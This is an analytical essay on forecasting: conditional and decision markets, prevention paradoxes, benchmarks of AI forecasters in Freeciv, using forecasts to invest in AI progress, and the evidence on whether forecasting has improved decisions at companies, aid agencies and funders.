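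Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of a contract that costs 12 cents. The buyer gets the 12 cents back if the condition isn't met; otherwise the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome. The price therefore estimates how likely the outcome is if people observe that the condition is met, which may differ from how likely it would be if somebody brought the condition about. Futarchy is economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using such markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier, with an example in which a society governed this way makes the wrong decision about a presidential election.

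The biological-risk figures may also partly reflect correlation rather than causation. An AI system that matches virologists on one test is probably better at many other things, so removing its knowledge of virology wouldn't necessarily lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.3%. The safeguard forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Governments that require screening may be more competent in other ways, which would make screening look more effective than it is, or they may have acted after a near miss, which would make it look less effective.

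One remedy is to ask about each type of model separately. In the example, forecasters would see that delay prevents ten incidents per 100 dangerous models but only one per 100 safe ones. This is more useful than the overall causal figures because a developer could then delay only the dangerous models. Real cases have many more variables. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could work through every combination of ten yes-or-no variables, 1,024 in all, which would be unreasonable to ask of people. At least one company already tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

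Forecasters can split the cases only by things they know about. If engineers delayed a model because of a secret, worrying test result, outside forecasters couldn't adjust for that result. But splitting the cases by every available variable would be a mistake. If delay works by giving staff time to fix a filter, comparing only models with equally good filters would make the delay look useless.

### Decision markets and random choices

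A developer could ask forecasters to predict the result of each option and promise to choose the one with the lowest predicted risk. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes this combination of conditional forecasts and a rule for acting on them as a decision market. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues point out that forecasters in such a market may have a reason to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked.

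For example, a market puts the chance of an incident at 20% with safeguard A and 70% with safeguard B. It pays traders according to how much they improve its Brier score. Dana knows that the figure for A is right and that the one for B should be 30%. If she corrects it honestly, the developer still chooses A, nobody learns how B would have done, and Dana earns nothing. If she says 19%, the developer chooses B. She can then expect to improve the score by

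> (0.70 − 0.30)² − (0.19 − 0.30)² = 0.148

Dana gets paid, and the developer ends up with a risk of 30% instead of 20%.

The solution is to choose partly at random. Let φₖ be the probability that the developer chooses option k, and let Sₖ be the score improvement that Dana expects if it does. If the developer divides each payment by the probability of the option it chose, her expected payment is

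> Σ φₖ × (Sₖ / φₖ) = Σ Sₖ

The probabilities cancel out, so Dana can't gain by influencing the choice and does best by being honest about every option. If the developer chose B only 1% of the time, it would multiply her payment for B by 100. Honesty would then earn her 0.16 on average, compared with 0.148 for the lie. The method fails if there is any option the developer would never choose, because nobody could score a forecast for that option. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises the theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if it chooses at random and gives every option a probability above zero.

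A developer would rarely agree to randomize its release decisions when the danger is serious. If it released one in every 100 models that it believed it should delay, and each release raised the risk of an incident from 10% to 20%, the average risk would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. But if an incident cost $10 billion, keeping forecasters honest this way would have an expected cost of $10 million per decision. After an incident, the developer would also have to explain that it had used a random draw to release a model it thought was dangerous.

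Making the bad choice rarer also makes rewards vary more and exposes the organiser to larger losses, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes. At $1,000 per point of Brier score, Dana's correction would earn her $160 on average, but she would receive nothing 99% of the time and win or lose $40,000 the other 1%.

Choosing at random also solves the earlier problem of delays seeming harmful. If a coin decided which models to delay, both groups would contain about the same share of dangerous models, and the incident rates would approach 5.5% and 11%. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to Dynomight that prices conditional on random decisions would give the right answer. For instance, a coin could make 5% of the decisions, and the market could refund all bets on the rest.

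The developer would still have trouble learning from its own releases, because it would need nearly 400 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.5% and 11%. Randomising is much more practical for small, frequent choices, such as which of two similar filters to use for each customer, because nobody has to accept an option that seems clearly worse and thousands of cases may accumulate within weeks.

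For larger decisions, *Proxy Forecasting* suggests forecasting a related outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. For example, a developer could ask forecasters whether an outside laboratory will find a certain capability in its model, have the laboratory run the test in any case, and use the forecasts to decide whether to release the model. The developer can then always pick the option it thinks best, but it has to work out how the test result relates to the risk. The creditworthiness paper also avoids random choices, but by having participants report at the same time without seeing one another's answers, so that none of them can be sure which decision their reports will produce.

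Forecasters who care about the decision itself still have an incentive to influence it. An engineer whose bonus depends on a release date may gain more from an early release than from any forecasting prize.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a developer will improve its security only if forecasters publish a chance above 10% that someone will steal its model files this year. The true chance is 30% without the improvements and 5% with them. Publishing any number above 10% would lower the chance to 5%, and publishing 10% or less would leave it at 30%, so any single number they publish will be wrong.

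Sempere calls this a prevention paradox. Forecasters can avoid it by giving both probabilities, 30% without the improvements and 5% with them. But the developer can then score only the forecast for the option it chose, just as a forecast of what would happen after a release can't be scored if a regulator stops the release.

The developer can still gather evidence about the other figure. Testers could attack a copy of the system without the improvements, and forecasters could predict beforehand whether the testers would get in. Professional testers may be better or worse than real thieves, but if they got in, that would at least show that the old security was weak. The developer could also score forecasts of the number of attempted break-ins, which its improvements would probably affect less than the number that succeed.

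For less serious questions, an organisation can keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. People then can't make a forecast wrong by acting on it, but they also can't use it to prevent harm.

Sempere also suggests chained forecasts, in which one group predicts what probability another group will give a year later. The first group gets a score after a year even if the danger is decades away. This takes more work, and a good score would only show that the first group had predicted the second group's opinion. If both groups shared a mistaken view, the first would still score well.

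### Testing AI forecasters in replayable games

Several companies that sell AI forecasts offer to answer conditional questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute found in about mid-2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They were working on a new benchmark.

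The institute tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing, and continue both versions. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them about later turns. They then changed a civilisation's government to a republic in one experiment and added 500 gold to its treasury in another.

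On average, nine models made better forecasts for the altered games when they knew about the change. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" alone would affect Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, close to its usual 0.169, but worsened to 0.360 with the change of government. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition, though not necessarily correctly. The researchers describe these experiments as demonstrations, too small for firm conclusions.

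Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 11 language models and 475 game worlds. They made 11 kinds of change, including to treasuries, cities and attitudes towards other civilisations. For each saved game they compared a real change with a placebo, a change that should have had little or no effect. They scored the predicted size of each effect as follows:

> score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

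A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the error is 150 and the score is −0.5.

Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. But in the main test, all 11 scored below zero on size, which means a developer would have made smaller errors by assuming its actions had no effect. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. The models' predictions changed about as much in response to placebos as to real changes. Even when the models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the actual effect.

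Models that were good at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably good at predicting the effects of an action. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 models at predicting quantities in unaltered games, but it was well behind Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of an effect. Knowledge of the game helped a great deal. On effect sizes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and patterns from other games, but no such manual exists for how people misuse AI models.

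Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, whereas a criminal may look for a way around a new filter. The gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be larger or smaller outside the game.

A developer can apply the placebo test to its own questions by asking an AI forecaster how much a new filter would reduce misuse, then asking the same about an irrelevant change, such as renaming the model. If the forecaster predicts as large a reduction from the new name, the developer should ignore the predicted effect of the filter. Overestimated effects can lead a developer to buy a safeguard that isn't worth its cost.

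## What can investors gain from forecasts of AI progress?

Most investors can't change how fast AI develops, so they usually need only forecasts of what will happen, not estimates of what an action would cause. But a forecast makes them money only if it differs from the one already reflected in the market price and is right where the two differ.

An AI forecaster that copies market prices can have an excellent Brier score and earn nothing. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an AI system passes some test. If the true chance of passing is 20%, an investor who forecasts 20% is exactly right but would only break even on average, before fees. If the true chance is 24% and she forecasts 30%, her forecast is less accurate than the market price, yet she makes an average of 4 cents on each contract she buys.

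### From capability to profit

An investor in shares also has to forecast the steps between a new capability and her own profit. If she correctly predicts that AI models will be able to do most routine office work by 2030 and buys shares in a developer, her profit still depends on those steps.

| Link | What happens by 2030 | Profit per share compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Customers use the models for ten times as many tasks | × 10 |
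| Revenue | Competition cuts the price per task by 75% | × 2.5 |
| Margin | Profit falls from 20 to 10 cents per dollar of revenue | × 1.25 |
| Ownership | The company issues 50% more shares to pay for chips | × 0.83 |

Profit per share falls by 17%, even though she was right about the technology and customers use far more of it. She would probably lose more than 17% if she had paid a price based on expected growth.

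Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe other reasons why investors who correctly forecast AI progress might not profit from buying shares. The first company to build transformative AI may be one whose shares the public can't buy, such as OpenAI when the paper was written. The developer may have promised to cap its profits or give some away, or a government may take it over. Shares would also be worthless if AI killed everyone.

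### Valuing a company across three scenarios

An investor can combine these uncertainties by valuing the company in several scenarios and weighting each value by its probability. The values below are hypothetical and already discounted to today's money.

| Scenario | Probability | Value per share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work and the company keeps high margins | 20% | $400 | $80 |
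| AI spreads steadily but competition keeps prices low | 50% | $100 | $50 |
| Demand disappoints and the company struggles to pay for its chips | 30% | $10 | $3 |
| Total | 100% | | $133 |

The share looks cheap at $120, but its value depends mostly on the probability of the first scenario. Moving five percentage points from the second scenario to the first adds $15, while moving five points from the third to the second adds only $4.50. An investor who gives the first scenario a 15% chance instead of 20%, and the second a 55% chance, values the share at $118 and shouldn't buy it. She would gain much more from researching the chance of a boom than the chance of a bust.

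Even if the expected value of $133 is right, the investor has a four-in-five chance of losing money, because the share is worth less than its $120 price in both scenarios other than the boom. If a forecaster had told her only the most likely scenario, she would have rejected a good investment. Besides the probabilities, she needs good estimates of the share's value in each scenario. If it would be worth $300 in a boom instead of $400, the expected value falls to $113, which is below the price.

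A price above $133 wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents generated except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. They accept a poor average return because the shares pay off when they most need the money. The model shows how such a premium could arise, but an investor would still have to judge how much of a real share price it explains.

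### What interest rates imply about AI

Government bonds pay the same whichever company wins, so they may be a better guide to what investors expect from AI. Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. In the simplest model,

> r = ρ + g/σ

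Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their risk of dying, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues also compared growth forecasts and interest rates across countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so only a very large shift in expectations would be noticeable in rates.

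US 10-year and 30-year real interest rates were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the online post that first set out their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could make $1 trillion from US Treasury bonds alone.

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of rapid growth. Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose lenders would have no use for money after AI transforms the world, either because everyone is dead or because nobody lacks anything. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, point out that these two outcomes affect bond prices in the same way. If the chance of such a transformation before a bond matures in T years is q, lenders need extra annual interest of about

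> −ln(1 − q) / T

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Extra interest, 10-year bond | Extra interest, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

On this theory, investors clearly don't assign a 50% chance to transformation within ten years, but they might assign a 20% chance to it within 30 years without a noticeable effect on interest rates.

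In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thinks the rise since the pandemic probably comes from monetary policy and the fight against inflation, with some contribution from companies borrowing to build data centres. If AI instead explained the whole rise from 1.6%, the formula would imply that investors had added a 29% chance of transformation within 30 years. Halperin thinks rates are evidence only against the most extreme growth within a short time, and that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected growth of 5%.

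More recent evidence complicates the theory. In a later version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. An investor who foresaw this progress and bet on rising rates would therefore have lost money.

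*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reached a similar result for the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around AI releases, four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. AI could still be a cause of the rise, because investors also get news about it on other days, such as when companies announce spending plans.

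In the simplest model, the falls mean that each release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or made them think an extreme outcome was less likely. If the effects on expected growth lasted and added up, 30 releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because investors were putting large sums into AI at the time.

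There are several other explanations:

- The gains may go to too few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had argued in their post that inequality would only dampen the rise in rates, because the newly rich would dominate the bond market and would want to save less.
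- AI may produce better goods as well as more of them. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that a dollar could then buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, which would be a reason to save.
- Growth improves public finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that when growth slows, American government spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Faster growth would therefore make Treasury bonds safer, and investors would accept a lower yield.

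Andrews and Farboodi also cite *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This fits the first explanation, since open models may spread the gains more widely, but it could also fit other explanations.

Professional investors also disagree. PIMCO thinks AI may lower real rates in the medium term, while AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) treats high long-term yields as a sign that the market expects AI to raise productivity. If Maresca's model is right, even a low ten-year rate is weak evidence of when transformative AI will arrive. An investor shouldn't change her own timeline much because of bond yields until economists can explain why yields fall on good news.

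### How much to stake

An investor who thinks the price is wrong still has to decide how much to bet. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out which stake makes capital grow fastest over many bets. For a contract that costs m and that she believes has a probability p of paying $1, it is

> share of capital to stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

If an investor believes an event has a 30% chance of happening and the market prices it at 20%, her stake is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5% of her capital. If the event happens, each dollar staked returns five, so her capital grows by half. If it doesn't, she loses the 12.5%.

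In general, the rule multiplies her capital by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the market's logarithmic score minus hers. Her capital therefore grows in the long run only if her average logarithmic score is better than the market's.

The market price is also evidence, since other people with money at risk helped to set it. If she moves her belief halfway towards the price, to 25%, the stake halves to 6.25%. The table shows the long-run growth of her capital per bet.

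| True chance | Stake of 12.5% | Stake of 6.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| 25% | +0.1% | +0.7% |
| 20% (the price was right) | −2.5% | −0.7% |

The smaller stake keeps about three-quarters of the growth if she was right, and avoids nearly three-quarters of the shrinkage if the price was right. If the true chance is 20%, after 50 such bets she would typically have 28% of her capital left with the larger stake and 70% with the smaller one. On average she would still break even, but only because a few very lucky runs would make up for many bad ones.

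The same reasoning applies to the share in the three scenarios. At a price of $120, the growth-maximising stake is about 9% of her capital if the boom has a 20% chance, and nothing if it has a 15% chance.

These stakes are for one bet at a time. Suppose she finds five contracts on AI progress, each priced at 20% when she believes the chance is 30%, and puts 12.5% of her capital into each. If the outcomes are independent and she is right about the chances, her capital grows by about 13% a round. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, so that they pay out together or not at all, her capital shrinks by 27% a round, even though each bet is favourable. In that case, she should divide a total of 12.5% of her capital among the five.

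A chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer would all suffer if demand for AI fell, so an investor who holds shares in all three should account for the correlation between them. For a single share, a common approximation is to invest a fraction of capital equal to the share's expected return above the safe interest rate, divided by the variance of its return. With an expected extra return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 40%, that is 31% of capital. For n similar shares with correlation r, the investor divides each stake by 1 + (n − 1)r. If r is 0.8, five such shares get 7.4% each, or 37% in total, which is only slightly more than the 31% for one share. A fund that owns 30 AI companies may therefore be much less diversified than it looks.

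Insurers face the same problem when they price cover for AI failures. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, expected claims are $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will very rarely exceed $20 million. But if all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. It has to hold capital or buy reinsurance to cover that loss, and include the cost in its premiums. The insurer therefore can't set premiums from the average failure rate alone, even if it forecasts that rate accurately.

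### What AI forecasters have earned

Several companies that sell AI forecasts have reported success in real markets. These claims come mostly from the companies themselves, as reported in Hindustan Times, Astral Codex Ten and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

| Company | Reported result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 6% gain on $100,000 at Kalshi | June to September 2026 |
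| FutureSearch | Beat the stock market by 25% | Not stated |
| Preseen | One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million at Kalshi | Seven months |
| Mantic | Customers use its forecasts in trading decisions | No returns published |

FutureSearch said it beat the stock market with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances purchases against bets on falling prices so that general market moves roughly cancel out. Outsiders can't tell whether the 25% figure was remarkable without knowing the dates, the sum invested or how much the returns varied. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, thinks AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on financial markets, but customers who use a forecast don't necessarily profit from it.

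Preseen's gain of about 55,000-fold was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to Hindustan Times. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a one-in-55,000 chance of such a gain. But if a million people each started with $35 and kept betting everything on long shots, about 18 of them could get there by luck, and the others would have no reason to publicize their results. This survivorship bias is a weaker objection if the developer made thousands of small bets, as an automated system can, because luck tends to cancel out over many bets. A full list of the bets, with their prices and sizes, would settle whether luck explains the gain.

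Even a skilled forecaster may not earn much in a small market. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Under the Kelly rule, a fund with $100 million would stake $12.5 million on a contract priced at 20% if the event's true chance were 30%. But if other traders will sell only $5,000 worth of contracts before the price reaches 30%, the fund can expect to make at most $2,500. FutureSearch's 6% gain was about $6,000, less than the $10,000 or more that one forecast from human superforecasters can cost.

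Small markets may also explain why these companies sell forecasts instead of keeping them secret. They can earn more in fees from hedge funds than from betting. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. But if many funds buy the same forecast and trade on it, the price will move towards it and the later buyers will gain nothing.

Most of these profits also have little to do with forecasting AI progress. Prediction markets cover subjects from elections to pop songs, and an AI forecaster can bet in hundreds of markets a week. An investor who buys contracts priced at 20% when the true probability is 30% needs about 140 independent bets for an 80% chance of showing that her profit wasn't luck. An AI forecaster could make that many within days, but someone who invests only in AI progress might find a handful a year, many of which would depend on the same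 few breakthroughs.

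## Has forecasting improved decisions in practice?

People who say that forecasting works may mean that forecasts are accurate, that decision-makers use them, or that decisions turn out better as a result. Most of the evidence, including nearly all the results from tournaments and benchmarks, concerns accuracy. But managers may ignore an accurate forecast, or use it and still decide no better than they would have without it. An investor who trades on a forecast can judge its value from her returns, but developers, governments and charities rarely have such a clear measure.

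### Prediction markets inside companies

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a private company that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. In the final version (2015), they call Koch only "Firm X". Employees at Google and Ford traded for small prizes, and those at Koch for prestige. Google's markets were mostly about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, Ford's were about car sales and possible new features, and Koch's were about economic figures, commodity prices and politics.

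| Company and subject | Source of the expert forecast | Market's mean squared error compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales of six models | Official sales forecaster | 26% lower |
| Google, demand for its products | Employee who set the ranges for the market | 27% lower |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | Employee who set the ranges | 8% lower |
| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | Employee who set the threshold | 9% lower |

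Ford's markets were compared with the strongest forecasts, because the company uses its official forecasts to plan production and order parts. But there were only 78 official forecasts, and if the markets and the official forecasts were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap in accuracy this large about one time in ten. The employees who set the ranges or thresholds at Google and Koch may not have tried very hard, since they only had to make the outcomes about equally likely.

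Google's traders were too optimistic, overpricing the best outcomes for the company by about 10 percentage points, and by about 24 points in markets on whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. Traders with better records bet against them, and the bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. A developer that asks its own staff whether a safeguard will be ready on time should probably expect similar optimism at first.

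There is much less evidence on what managers did with the prices. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that employees had bet heavily against the company hiring a senior executive for an important new project, a goal it had missed for six quarters in a row. Managers investigated, changed the kind of candidate they wanted, and met the goal that quarter. The market may have prompted the change, but managers could have seen the six failures without it.

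Ford announced in 2011 that it had decided against a branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. In the 15 days that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could analyse, this market was the worst calibrated of those they studied. Employees greatly overestimated how well focus groups would respond to features with lukewarm support. This bias may not have harmed the decision, because a feature that even over-optimistic traders rated poorly was unlikely to please a focus group. But Ford never sold the vacuum cleaner, so nobody knows whether customers would have bought it.

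Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted an internal market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz were not free to name. The managers may have wanted to avoid an early measure of their own performance, or may already have known about the problems and not wanted to discourage staff. A forecast of failure can also count as inside information, which restricts employees from trading the company's shares. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

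The companies in the study later discontinued these markets, as the economist Robin Hanson has pointed out, even though the markets were more accurate than the companies' experts.

### Aid released by a flood forecast

An organisation can make sure it uses a forecast by agreeing beforehand what the forecast will trigger. The United Nations tried this in 2020 on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, deciding in advance who would receive money before a severe flood and which fund would pay.

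The rule had two stages. The World Food Programme would start preparing, including phoning households to check their details, if forecasters saw more than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three consecutive days. It would send the cash if the forecast five days ahead put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The agency then sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. Anticipation Hub puts each payment at $53, so the total was about $1.2 million. The agency paid more than half the households on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak. In the 2019 floods, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

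Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, surveyed 6,803 of the households that were sent cash and compared them with 2,235 households from the same lists that did not receive any because they had no active account with the mobile-payment company the agency used.

| Outcome | Households without the cash | Difference with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | −18 points |
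| Took any step to prepare | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | +0.4 |

The figure for going without food is the most striking but also one of the least reliable, because people were recalling the flood five months later. By then, the differences in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared, although adults in the households that received cash were eating better.

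The households with active accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in other ways that the survey didn't measure. A bigger limitation is that Pople and colleagues compared early cash with no cash. They couldn't compare it with the same cash sent just after the flood, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the forecast and how much from the $53. The cash did lead people to prepare, which they could only do before the water rose. The payment itself may also have served as a warning.

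These conditions were unusually favourable for a trigger. Decades of investment in measuring and modelling the river had made the forecasts very accurate, and a false alarm would still have given money to very poor people. An AI developer that delays a release because of a false alarm gets no comparable benefit, and it has no long record of similar forecasts. It could still copy the two stages by starting cheap preparations on an early forecast and waiting for a later one before doing anything expensive.

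### The dispute over funding

Much of the money for research on forecasting has come from effective altruists, who try to give where their donations will do the most good. In 2026, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay on their online forum, argued that nearly $100 million of this money had produced no demonstrably better decisions. The essay came from a forecaster who had ranked first on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year and had made a five-figure profit on Polymarket.

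He compared forecasting to blockchain, saying that enthusiasts of both look for problems to fit the tool. Charities could point to hens no longer kept in cages and lives saved from malaria, but he saw no comparable results from forecasting. He also thought donors had funded the wrong things. If forecasts were so useful, he argued, donors would mostly pay forecasting teams to answer important questions, but they had paid for platforms and software. He suspected that forecasting remained popular because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

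The critic's total was rough. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that the centre had never received the millions he attributed to it and earned most of its income from clients. The critic accepted the correction and said he had added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets. Another commenter guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term causes, and only if the total included projects such as METR's tests of AI models.

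The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which the critic said had received tens of millions of dollars, also replied. He said the institute's work had informed decisions about frontier AI companies' safety frameworks, and that the institute had advised senior American national security officials. Most of the details were confidential.

He said that findings from the institute's 2022 tournament helped inspire Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. The tournament suggested that AI models would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Outsiders can partly check his account, because the funder's public description of the programme cites the tournament. This is reasonable evidence that the forecasts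 influenced a decision, but nobody has shown that the new benchmarks were a better use of the money than what the funder would otherwise have supported.

The chief executive conceded that he had been "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities, and would have preferred to identify experts whom people should trust. He also conceded that forecasts of policies' effects were still hard to fit to decision-makers' needs. He thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that any of them are worth the money.

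An employee of Founders Pledge, another organisation that funds forecasting, partly agreed with the critic. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%, so he saw little value in making forecasts more precise. He thought the main benefit came from the work of producing them, because people have to write clear questions, find out where they disagree and break their reasoning into steps. If he is right, an organisation could get much of the benefit from mediocre forecasts, and a better Brier score would be a poor measure of success.

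Coefficient Giving has since closed its Forecasting Fund, which made $15.9 million of grants in 2025. The closure doesn't settle the argument, because the organisation's other funds can still support forecasting, and the critic himself expected it to keep making at least $5 million of such grants.

### What confidential claims can establish

The Swift Centre's representative said the centre had also worked with frontier AI companies to inform their decisions and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but he couldn't give details either. His account and the institute's make it quite likely that some AI companies have asked for forecasts and looked at them. Clients who pay for forecasts presumably expect some benefit, though they may also want a respected outsider to support a decision they have already made.

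The claims are much weaker evidence that decisions improved. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecasting organisation's work improved a company's safety policy. If it did, the organisation would say it had informed the policy perhaps 95% of the time. If it didn't, the staff might still say so in good faith, perhaps 75% of the time, because they saw the company use their work but not what it would have done otherwise. The claim should then raise the outsider's estimate only to about 56%.

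A company could provide stronger evidence by publishing a specific account of the safeguard it had planned, the forecast it received and what it changed. If companies publish such an account in 30% of the cases where forecasts helped and 3% of those where they didn't, an outsider who reads one should raise their probability that the forecast helped from 50% to 91%. If the details are too sensitive to publish, an independent reviewer could compare the company's plans from before and after the forecast and report only how many changed and why.

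Even a confirmed change to a decision might not be an improvement. The critic replied to the Swift Centre that helping AI companies could do more harm than good, since they might advance faster. A forecast that lets a company release a model sooner at little risk to itself may be good for the company but bad for the public. Anyone who claims that forecasting improved a decision should therefore say by whose standards.

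### Have AI questions come closer to decisions?

Sempere complained in 2023 that few forecasting questions about AI were tied to decisions. He found this odd because modern forecasting research began as an attempt to improve American intelligence reports, which officials used directly. He also thought that platforms encouraged forecasters to answer many questions quickly, when an in-depth report with a few predictions would often be more useful.

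More forecasters now ask questions that could affect a decision. The panel on biological risk estimated the effect of particular safeguards, the EU Code calls for developers to estimate when they will reach new risk tiers, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grant decisions. But there is still little public evidence that forecasts have changed decisions, and none of the 12 safety frameworks assessed in 2025 stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before the company must act.

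Public prediction markets have a similar problem. In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted that monthly trading on these markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions, but sport made up 81% of the volume at Kalshi and 37% at Polymarket. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had once predicted that large markets on world events would revolutionise society. Now a market gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power within the month. Alexander believed the number and used it to judge how important the protests in Iran were, but he didn't feel that society had been revolutionised.

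One of his explanations is that the probabilities may not matter much. An American diplomat might adjust a plan slightly if the chance were 40% instead of 20%, but most readers would do nothing differently. Another explanation is that the markets cover the wrong questions. The questions he cares about, such as whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race, are often about the distant future, depend on a condition, or are hard to settle.

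### What a fair test would look like

Researchers could test whether forecasts improve decisions by choosing at random which decisions receive one. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to do this at Google by randomising which company goals had a prediction market, to see whether the markets affected the results. They gave up after calculating that they could detect only an implausibly large effect.

Google would have struggled to detect a modest benefit from its prediction markets. It ran roughly 120 markets on its own products and projects in two and a half years, and it advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. If it had run markets on only half of those goals, the markets would have had to raise the success rate from 65% to about 86%, by a rough calculation, to give Google an 80% chance of detecting a benefit.

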